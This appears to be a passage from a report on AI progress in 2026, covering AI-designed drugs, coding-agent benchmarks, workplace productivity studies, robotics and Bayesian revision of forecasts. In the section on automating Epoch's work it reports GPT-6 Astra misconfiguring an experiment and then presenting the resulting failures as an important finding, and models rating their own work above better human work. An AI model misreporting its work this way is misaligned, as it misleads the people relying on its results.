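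The low yes-or-no scores also call for caution because GPT-5.4 did hardly any better on advances from before its training data ended, which it could have read about. It got about 50% of those questions right. Some questions describe a real result with a detail changed, so the test may partly measure how well models notice such changes. The study is stronger evidence against using these models to choose between research projects than for a lasting limit on AI.

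Specialised systems may do better on narrower questions. The start-up BioinvestGPT simulates clinical trials, and in July it gave Reuters its predictions for several major ones. Five of the first six were correct, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, but it wrongly predicted success for pelacarsen, a heart drug. Four of the six drugs had disappointing results, so predicting disappointment every time would have been right four times. The company needs a much longer record before drug makers can safely cancel trials on its advice.

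### Drugs in clinical trials

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Three candidates that arguably fit that description have reached Phase III, the large trials that usually come before approval.

| Drug and condition | What AI did | Results so far | Next step |
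|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Machine learning and physical simulation helped assess over 13,000 compounds | Phase III: clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% of patients, against 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase IIa: lung capacity up 98.4 mL on the top dose, down 20.3 mL on placebo | Phase III results around October 2029 |
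| GB-0895, severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Phase III began in January 2026 | Phase III results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib, the drug closest to approval, has the weakest claim to be an AI discovery. The head of research at Nimbus, which found it, rejects the label "first AI-approved drug" for a compound identified in 2020. Rentosertib has a much stronger claim. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that Insilico chose it as a candidate 18 months after identifying the target, instead of the usual three to four years. But its encouraging result comes from 71 patients over 12 weeks, and the Phase III trial will treat about 320 patients for a year.

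Other projects have failed or fallen behind. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not given any drug to a patient by late November, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had earlier moved the target for its first trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, according to IntuitionLabs.

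AI-designed drugs have a good record in Phase I, but it has not clearly carried over to Phase II. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that a review in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". According to the review, AI-designed drugs face the same obstacle as conventional ones, which is showing that they work in patients. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* is more hopeful, reporting that 45% of drugs at young companies built around AI advance from Phase II, compared with 29% across the industry.

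That difference would be valuable if it lasted. About 12% of drug candidates that enter human trials now win approval, so companies have to test roughly eight to get one medicine. If Phase II success rose from 29% to 45% and nothing else changed, they would need to test between five and six. But the 45% comes from limited data. If it were based on 20 drugs, for example, nine would have advanced, and a group with the ordinary 29% rate would do at least that well by chance about one time in ten.

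Faster discovery can also move the bottleneck to clinical trials. In Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value*, Jean-Philippe Vert, who heads the AI company Bioptimus, expects too many drug candidates to reach trials, where companies already struggle to find enough patients. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh, whom Primack and Rychlewski quote, expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork but not with the hardest part, enrolling and monitoring patients at hundreds of sites.

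The present record is a reason to doubt promises of quick cures, but it is weak evidence about how well today's AI can design drugs, because the drugs now in late trials come from older methods. A candidate that GPT-6.2 helped design in late 2026 would probably not have Phase II results before about 2029, and it would reach patients in the mid-2030s if trials and review took the usual eight years.

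### What Epoch AI expected by 2030

In 2025 Epoch AI predicted this mixture of fast and slow progress. It extended trends on existing tests and expected desk-based research to flourish while physical research advanced proportionally less. The table compares some of its expectations with the position in late 2026. BixBench tests the analysis of biological data, and its score comes from prg.sh.

| Area | Epoch AI in 2025 | Late 2026 |
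|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AI might prove substantial results alone before 2030 | AI did so in 2026 |
| Analysis of biological data | No clear progress yet on BixBench | GPT-Rosalind scored 75% in April |
| Open-ended questions about biology | AI would solve the existing tests by 2030, with large uncertainty | Record scores on other tests of biological knowledge |
| Protein binders | Successful demonstrations, but not for every target | Claude found binders for 14 of 15 targets |
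| Scientists' desk work | At least 10–20% more productive | OpenAI estimates months saved on the brain atlas |
| New medicines | Current AI research unlikely to lead to approved drugs by 2030 | No approvals |

Epoch AI was most cautious where it had no trend to extend. In 2025, AI had not shown much progress at proving new theorems on its own, and the BixBench benchmark was too new to show a trend, so Epoch's method could not give a firm date for either. AI then improved on both within about a year. Epoch's expectations for protein design and biological knowledge seem likely to hold, though the new evidence comes partly from different tests. The productivity forecast is harder to judge, because time saved on one large analysis does not show how much more an average scientist gets done in a year.

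Epoch AI's prediction about medicines has held so far and is likely to hold until 2030. Approval of zasocitinib in 2027 would not contradict it, because Epoch AI excluded drugs that came from earlier AI methods. Even rentosertib, whose main results are due in October 2029, would need approval within 14 months of those results to arrive before the end of 2030.

Epoch AI based this forecast on the current rules for drug trials, which could change. KSL reports that US health regulators announced measures to speed up trials in autumn 2026. Once discovery takes only a year, making it instant would save just that year, while cutting the eight years of trials and review by a fifth would save more than a year and a half.

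## Engineering and industry: from ability to output

A software company can put an AI-written change into its product on the day it is finished, while a drug company has to wait years for trials, so any increase in output from more capable AI would appear first in software. For a high test score to lead to profit, the model has to manage a realistic task, somebody has to accept the work, the work has to reach customers, and customers have to pay more for it than it cost. Researchers have measured most of these steps in software, and the gains are smaller at the later steps.

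### Passing tests and getting accepted

Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a test the data company built from 65 changes its engineers had already made to its code, most in a codebase of 43 million lines. For each change, an agent received the old code and a description of what to build, and had three attempts. The best agent, running on Anthropic's Opus 5, passed the hidden tests at least once for 62 of the 65 changes.

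Counting the best of three attempts overstates how well an agent performs. Changes that involved both Java and C++ passed in only 55% of attempts, but three independent attempts at 55% give a 91% chance of at least one success. Someone still has to identify the attempt that works, and an engineer building something new doesn't have a finished set of tests for that.

A project's maintainers may also refuse a change that passes every test. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) measures this. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, asked more than 20 open-source maintainers to write tasks and grading criteria for their own code. They spent over 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and any other solution earns a weighted share of the remaining points.

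Claude Opus 5.5 led at the October launch with 45.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). No solution can score above 100%, so at least 49% of Fable's solutions must have met all the blocking criteria, and the true share is probably somewhat higher.

The models lose points mainly on requirements that the instructions don't state. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which leading models already score very high, one task asks for a faster version of a program for comparing networks. It lists the features to omit and requires a speedup of at least 5,000 times. A FrontierCode task, by contrast, may mention a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and a good engineer would fix both. Maintainers also expect a contributor to reuse existing functions,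 follow the project's habits and write tests that would catch a real fault.

Larger tasks also separate the models more. The reference solutions in FrontierCode 2.0 change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. The eight models that Cognition compared scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the older version, a range of 11 points, and between 17.7% and 45.5% on the new one, a range of 28 points. A buyer who chose a cheap model based on the older scores would therefore have been disappointed by its results on larger tasks.

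### The large rewrites of 2026

Some engineers used AI to rewrite large programs in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, about 535,000 lines of code, to the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line.

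These projects had an advantage over most engineering because the old program already defined what the new one had to do. Engineers could run both and compare the results, so a rewrite is close to a verifiable task. Epoch AI and METR built the MirrorCode benchmark on the same principle, with an agent having to reproduce the behaviour of an existing program without seeing its code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program in 14 hours for $251, a job that would take an engineer without AI two to 17 weeks.

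No model that Epoch AI had tested by June could reproduce any of the largest programs. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. The remaining faults limit the program's value to a company whose customers depend on it, because the company's engineers would have to find and fix them in code they had not written.

An agent can also build something large without an original to copy. An Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 design an operating system from an empty folder, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents over eight days, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The operating system starts on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and a working network connection. It is still a prototype that no business depends on, so it is evidence about ability but not yet about output.

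### From accepted changes to software that people use

The best evidence from inside a firm comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technical head told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

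AI probably caused only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared developers at the company within the same month, to exclude anything that affected all of them, and found that AI had raised output 1.46-fold at April 2026 usage levels. Two stricter methods gave an average increase of only 14% to 18%, though they tend to understate an effect that grows over time. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61 and the number of new features roughly doubled, so the developers were not simply cutting their work into smaller pieces.

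Human reviewers could not keep up, because each had about twice as many changes to check. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from 19% to 84%. People also commented less on the changes they reviewed. The steady rate of reversals is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it would not reveal code that becomes hard to maintain two years later.

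The cost of using the main AI tool also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month. At 44.3 changes a month, that is about $19 a change, more than ten times the figure nine months earlier but still cheap compared with an engineer's time. He and his colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it paid for AI tools without setting limits. Even there, the gain was 44% in code started since 2022 but only 12% in older code, which is mostly what many banks and manufacturers run on. The 12% gain was not statistically significant.

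Pull requests are still an early stage of production. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through all the later stages. It matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

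| What they counted | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times (up 180%) |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times (up 50%) |
| Releases | 1.3 times (up 30%) |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that firms build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

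To explain the shrinking gains, they use a production function in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is very low. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, a single stage looks like this:

output = (½ · c⁻³ + ½ · h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here c is the amount of code and h is the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it, both relative to their old levels. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If c rises to 2.8 and h stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if c rose to 2.8 and AI also made review and release 1.5 times as productive, output would rise by 80%. As with the bottleneck in laboratory research, a better code-writing model adds little to output unless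 the slower stages improve too. The company that He and colleagues studied was trying to improve those stages by moving reviews to AI.

### Why a good average can hide unreliable work

Finished products are harder to count outside software, so researchers ask whether an employer would accept the work. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back.

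A careful researcher would have caught some of the errors. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

Epoch AI tested newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, at about 82%. Neither met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level when analysing a data centre. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and to rate their own work above better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly level on the ECI, Epoch AI's own index, so their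 ECI scores did not predict the 17-point difference in this kind of work.

A model can meet most of the criteria and still fail nearly every task, because an employer needs all the important ones met at once. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one independently with probability q, the chance of meeting all ten is q¹⁰:

- With q = 65%, it is about 1%.
- With q = 82%, it is about 14%.
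- With q = 97%, it is about 74%.

Average scores can rise for a long time while almost no work is good enough to accept, and then a modest further rise can make most of it acceptable. This pattern is useful for forecasting, even though real requirements are not independent and some matter more than others.

Consistency is a related problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, all based on questions that some model had got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the question.

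The loss can be larger on harder material. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, in which GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions. If all the questions were equally difficult, that would imply a 91% success rate on a single attempt. If the model always got some questions right and always got the others wrong, the single-attempt rate would also be 62.5%. A firm could manage the second case more easily, because it could learn which questions to keep for its staff.

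Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the Google test, and letting models reason for longer helped far less there than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) likewise found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that are also easy for people and involve skills such as counting, reading text in images and following moving objects. Office workers can often avoid the problem by giving the model text, but engineers usually can't when they need a model to read a dimension from a drawing or notice that two parts overlap.

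### Paid jobs

The fastest recent gains have been on the Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It uses 240 real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, which were worth more than $140,000 in total and took people an average of 29 hours each. Professionals judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of the jobs in October 2025, 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

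That is four doublings in about 13 months. Such a rise would be hard to explain if benchmarks were improving while useful ability stood still. The score can't keep doubling, since one more doubling would bring it to 83% and a second would exceed 100%. The November figure also depends on one model, Fable 5.2, and the next best scored 21.3%. The test covers only jobs that a person can do entirely on a computer from a written brief, without talking to the client or working for months.

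AI did best at sound effects, logos, reports and collecting data. Architectural plans and 3D models of houses were among the hardest jobs because they consist of many files that must agree. A wall that is 10 centimetres too short in one drawing makes the others wrong, so these jobs are a severe version of the q¹⁰ problem.

### Machines, chips and robots

The GDPx test includes more engineering. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, wrote its 206 tasks with 14 specialised data suppliers. The tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, hardware design and materials science. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report that the best model scored 12% when the test appeared on 1 November. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3%, with Fable 5.2 second at 16.4%.

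The overall score understates what the models can do in engineering if they did worse in the other fields. Safety filters blocked some answers in cybersecurity and biology, and partly correct work earned no credit on the legal and financial tasks. Still, Kan and colleagues chose the fields because they expect the most advanced AI to be most valuable there, and the best model failed at most of the work. The top two models also ranked in the opposite order on Epoch AI's test, so rankings on one test don't reliably predict rankings on the other.

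Many engineering jobs have no benchmark score. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with an official list of American occupations. The benchmarks cover 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 19 of the 56 in architecture and engineering. Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers, counts an occupation as covered if the benchmarks contain at least five prompts for one of its tasks, so a covered job may still be mostly untested. A forecaster who relies on progress across benchmarks is mainly seeing progress in the kinds of work that are easiest to put on a computer and grade.

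AI has become much better at controlling robots. The Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi quotes Anthropic as saying that the model also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. In Anthropic's demonstrations with real robots, the model solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. With a general model that can do this without special training, a factory would not have to pay for a new control program for every task.

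A factory robot must be far more reliable than one in a demonstration. A robot that performs one operation a minute makes 480 attempts in an eight-hour shift. At a 99% success rate, it fails about five times a shift, and each failure may damage a part or stop the line. At 99.9%, it fails about once every two shifts. If the RoboDojo score were a success rate, a robot scoring 64.9% would fail about 168 times a shift. Conventional industrial robots avoid most of these failures by repeating fixed movements in controlled surroundings. A general model is therefore more likely to be useful first in work that varies too much for these robots, such as handling laboratory samples.

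The evidence on design is mostly examples. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2's results in designing hardware devices "promising" but gives no success rate. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking the model to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console. Without public instructions, it worked out how to control the lights and the knob, and it wrote six games that worked on the first try. The model had to understand an unfamiliar device, but the device already existed. A chip designer, by contrast, has to wait months for the first samples from a factory, and a mistake found then can mean paying for another round.

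### What firms report

Most firms do not yet use AI enough for these limits to matter. A quarter of American businesses use it, and more than 60% of those in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. Roughly seven in ten users therefore use it less than daily, unlike a developer who lets an agent write most of the code.

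In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before, even though the models had improved greatly in the meantime. Profit is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since competing firms may pass their savings on to customers through lower prices. This figure also doesn't measure whether the effect grew at companies that already reported one. But if better models had quickly made AI profitable for firms that had gained nothing from it, the share should have risen.

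### Slow adoption or missing abilities

One explanation is that existing models could already produce much more than they do, but firms are slow to adapt. Soft Machines' 2025 essay *The economic impact of AI* compares language models to spreadsheets, which changed most office work, but only after firms had changed their procedures to suit them. In that scenario, productivity growth recovers after a delay, perhaps to the rates of the 1990s, and progress in the physical world remains slower. The essay presents this as roughly the view of economists and policy makers outside the AI business.

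The other explanation is that the models lack abilities that benchmarks rarely test. Naam argues that benchmark designers favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of the mess of real work. Zvi makes a similar complaint in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. If this is the main cause, firms that hesitate are not making a mistake, and new procedures alone will not help them much.

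Missing abilities explain today's gap better than slow adoption does in work that calls for judgement or has many parts that must fit together. At Epoch AI, testers gave the models the tasks directly, with no purchasing or legal approval needed, and the work was still not good enough. Slow adoption cannot explain those results, nor can it explain the results of GDPx or the freelance jobs that AI failed.

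The software studies give slow adoption more support. At the company with the doubling target, developers produced 1.51 times as much three months after they started using AI and 1.99 times as much after nine months, which suggests that people need time to learn to use it. But better models came out during the same months. He and colleagues tried to separate the two causes but could not, because an invented release date, in a month without a new model, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Their data are therefore compatible with either explanation.

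The two explanations lead to different expectations for the end of 2028:

| | If adoption is the main obstacle | If missing abilities are the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Software releases | Catch up with coding activity as firms reorganise, even with today's models | Stay far behind until AI can judge work as well as produce it |
| Firms reporting an effect on profit | Well above 37%, with early adopters ahead | Near 37% until models improve, then a rapid rise in some fields |
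| Late adopters | Need years to catch up | Catch up quickly by buying a better model |
| Human review of code | Keeps falling without more faults | Stops falling, or faults increase |
| Physical engineering | Gains spread slowly from firms that use AI well now | Few gains until models see and check designs reliably |

AI progress could continue even if models still lack some necessary abilities. The best score on the freelance jobs rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so models are acquiring at least some of what they lacked. If that continues, the calculation with ten requirements suggests that output could stay low for a while and then rise suddenly in one kind of work after another. In that case, a 2027 survey showing flat profits would be weak evidence that capability had plateaued.

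Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI removed the task of making basic charts from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and that Epoch now uses AI for part of that work. Adoption took little time once the model was good enough, because a research group can change how it makes charts in an afternoon. A car maker whose AI could design an acceptable brake would still have to test the brake, certify it and set up a factory to make it.

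## How to revise the forecast when new results arrive

The appliedAI Institute published its probabilities on 6 August 2026, before most of that year's mathematical results. Anyone who uses them in December has to decide how far to adjust them. Under Bayes' rule, the size of the adjustment depends on how likely the new results would have been under each possible future.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

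The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so a probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. For two competing hypotheses, Bayes' rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are a forecaster's odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose a forecaster gives a hypothesis a 20% probability, then sees evidence that is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:4 by 3 gives posterior odds of 3:4, or a probability of about 43%. Evidence that is equally probable either way, however impressive, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

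With three or more outcomes, a forecaster multiplies each outcome's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that outcome, then divides each product by the sum of the products. The forecaster has to estimate the probabilities of the evidence, and those used below are illustrative.

### How surprising was the Navier–Stokes solution?

LEAP collected its forecasts on the Millennium Prize Problems between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Take one forecaster who gave the panel's median of 20% for an AI-assisted solution by 2030, and another who gave 50%. For illustration, assume that a correct published solution is enough, without the Clay Institute's approval, and that each forecaster thought the monthly risk constant from September 2025 to December 2030. If P is the probability for all 64 months, the probability for the first 12 is:

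1 − (1 − P)^(12/64)

This gives 4.1% for the 20% forecaster and 12.2% for the 50% forecaster. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution appeared about a year into the period, so it favours the 50% forecaster by about 3 to 1. Someone who had trusted both equally should now give the 50% forecaster a weight of 75%.

That shift is modest for such a famous event. The ratio also depends on how each forecaster spread the probability over time. A forecaster who gave 20% but expected AI to need several more years of improvement might have put only 1% on the first year. The ratio would then be 12 to 1.

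A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed ten weeks later. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. On the constant-risk assumption, the two forecasters gave a second solution within ten weeks probabilities of only 0.8% and 2.6%. The result again favours the 50% forecaster by about 3 to 1, but that forecaster's 2.6% was also a poor forecast, and Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the hypotheses a forecaster has listed.

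Suppose the list had included a third view, that AI had a 95% chance of success by 2030, and the forecaster had initially given it a weight of 10% and the other two 45% each. Its weight would have risen to 37% after the Navier–Stokes solution and to about 75% after the Riemann proof. Including an extreme view at a low weight does little harm, and it lets a forecaster revise the forecast quickly if results support that view.

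### General capability

For general capability, a forecaster can use the appliedAI Institute's probabilities as the prior. The forecaster then updates them on all the mathematical results from September to November 2026, counted as a single observation.

| Outcome by August 2029 | Prior | Probability of the autumn results (illustrative) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
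| Continued pace | 50% | 30% | 15% | 36% |
| Accelerated pace | 45% | 60% | 27% | 64% |

The products add up to 42.1%, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The 2% is low because systems only marginally better than August's would be unlikely to produce such results. It may be too low, because models already on sale reproduced one of OpenAI's August proofs. But raising it to 10% increases the posterior probability of a plateau only to 1.2%.

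The split between a continued pace and an accelerated one is less certain. If the autumn results were equally likely under both, say 60% each, the posterior for acceleration would be 47%, almost the same as the prior. Numbers close to these would suit someone who thinks the results came mainly from a backlog of problems that models could already solve.

The near-disappearance of the plateau also has little bearing on whether a stall begins in 2027. The appliedAI Institute measures a plateau from the best systems of August 2026, so the autumn's gains are direct evidence against it. But the autumn would have looked much the same if progress were about to stall. Suppose a stall beginning in 2027 has a prior of 5%, taken from the continued and accelerated outcomes, and the autumn results have a probability of 45% under it, halfway between 30% and 60%. Its posterior is still about 5%.

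The institute recommends some measures, such as AI training for public administrations, whatever happens. It recommends others, including emergency tax plans and preparations for sudden mass job losses, only if progress accelerates. Revising the forecast from 45% to 64% therefore strengthens the case only for the second group.

### Applied domains

A manufacturer or drug company instead needs to forecast whether AI's contribution to results in its own field will stall, keep growing at the recent pace or accelerate over the next three years. An illustrative prior is 30%, 50% and 20%. The same autumn results might have probabilities of 50%, 60% and 80% under these outcomes, because AI could have proved the same theorems even if drug trials and factories were about to see no further gains. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 15%, 30% and 16%, and dividing by their sum gives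 a posterior of about 25%, 49% and 26%.

The same proofs cut the probability of a general plateau by a factor of about 20 but lowered the probability of an applied stall by only five percentage points. The different priors explain little of this gap. With the appliedAI Institute's prior and the applied likelihoods, the probability of a plateau would fall only from 5% to 4%. The gap comes mainly from how strongly success in mathematics depends on the outcome being forecast. The next table keeps the applied prior and varies the strength of that dependence.

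| Link between the autumn results and the applied outcome | Illustrative likelihoods (stall / continue / accelerate) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 60 / 60% | 30 / 50 / 20% |
| Weak | 50 / 60 / 80% | 25 / 49 / 26% |
| Moderate | 30 / 50 / 70% | 19 / 52 / 29% |
| Strong | 10 / 40 / 70% | 8 / 54 / 38% |
| As strong as for general capability | 2 / 30 / 60% | 2 / 54 / 43% |

The middle outcome stays near 50% throughout, while the probability of a stall ranges from 30% to 2%. Two people who agree on every fact about the proofs can therefore still disagree widely about the chance of a stall, and they need evidence about the link, rather than more proofs, to resolve the disagreement.

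Zvi quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". According to Understanding AI, models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. A forecaster who finds the second view plausible would give the proofs a high probability even if applied progress stalls.

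The results of 2026 outside mathematics fit the weak and moderate rows best. General models learned to design proteins that bind, which would be odd if progress in mathematics had no link to progress elsewhere, but the best of them still failed at most of the professional tasks in GDPx. The right row differs by field, with theoretical physics near the bottom of the table and medicine, where experiments are slow, near the top. The link grows stronger over longer periods. If mathematical ability helps AI improve AI research, better models will eventually reach every field, but much of that effect would come after a three-year forecast ends.

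### Counting one cause several times

The examples treat the autumn as one observation. Suppose a forecaster counts five of its results separately: Navier–Stokes, the October release, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the Riemann hypothesis and VP versus VNP. If each is twice as probable at an accelerated pace as at a continued one, and the forecaster treats them as independent, the likelihood ratio is 2⁵, or 32. The probability of acceleration, leaving the plateau aside, then rises from 47% to 97%. Counted as a single observation with a ratio of 2, the same results would raise it to 64%.

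These results share causes, because they came from a few companies' models, trained in similar ways, and some built on others. The Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* describes OpenAI's October result on the zeros of the zeta function as an important stepping stone to the full Riemann hypothesis. Zvi reports that Levent Alpöge's own timeline of the Riemann proof begins with another OpenAI announcement from the same day.

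The correct method is to estimate how probable each result was given the earlier ones. After Navier–Stokes, a forecaster might think each further result 90% probable at an accelerated pace and 80% at a continued one, a ratio of 1.125. The ratio for all five results is then 2 × 1.125⁴, or about 3.2, which gives a probability of 74%. A later result can still deserve more weight. Jonathan Keating, who had never expected to see the October result proved in his lifetime, called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

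A forecaster can also count evidence twice if the prior already includes it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves, including a straight line and one that steepens over time, predicted data left out of the fit. In April it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. A forecaster who starts from the institute's August figures should not add this finding if the institute had already allowed for it, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it had.

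### What companies choose to publish

A company that tries thousands of problems and announces its successes will nearly always have something impressive to announce. If AI has a 3% chance of solving each of 100 famous problems within a year at a continued pace, and a 6% chance at an accelerated pace, then a solution to one problem named in advance has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of acceleration. But the chance of at least one solution among the 100 is 95% at a continued pace and 99.8% at an accelerated pace, a ratio of only 1.05. The number of solutions would be informative, since we would expect about three at a continued pace and six at an accelerated pace, but only if the company also disclosed how many problems it had tried.

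This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody selected it after the fact for being easy for AI. Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, calls it the one mathematical result that people had named for decades as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had already used it as an example of a task for a very powerful system.

Selection can also mislead a forecaster who ignores why a question was asked. Before the announcement, someone asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. People rarely ask about a 40-day window for a problem that has been open since 1859, so the question was a hint that a proof might already exist. According to Zvi, Claude later said that missing this hint was its biggest mistake.

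### Results that everyone expected

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the problems that happened to come up revealed little about new abilities, although many people treated the result as a breakthrough.

The article relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50, a level only two other problems had reached since 2000. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and its specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Success on the five was therefore likely whether progress was slow or fast, and failure on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. A creative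 problem somewhat easier than the sixth would have better distinguished slow progress from fast.

A result that is uninformative on one question can still be informative on another. Epoch AI did find one sign of better reliability in work that is hard to verify. The models wrote five proofs in ordinary language without a logical gap, although they had only one submission for each problem and no program could check such proofs automatically.

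Probability theory limits how far an expected result can move anyone. A forecaster's present probability must equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

prior = P(E) × (posterior if E happens) + (1 − P(E)) × (posterior if E does not happen)

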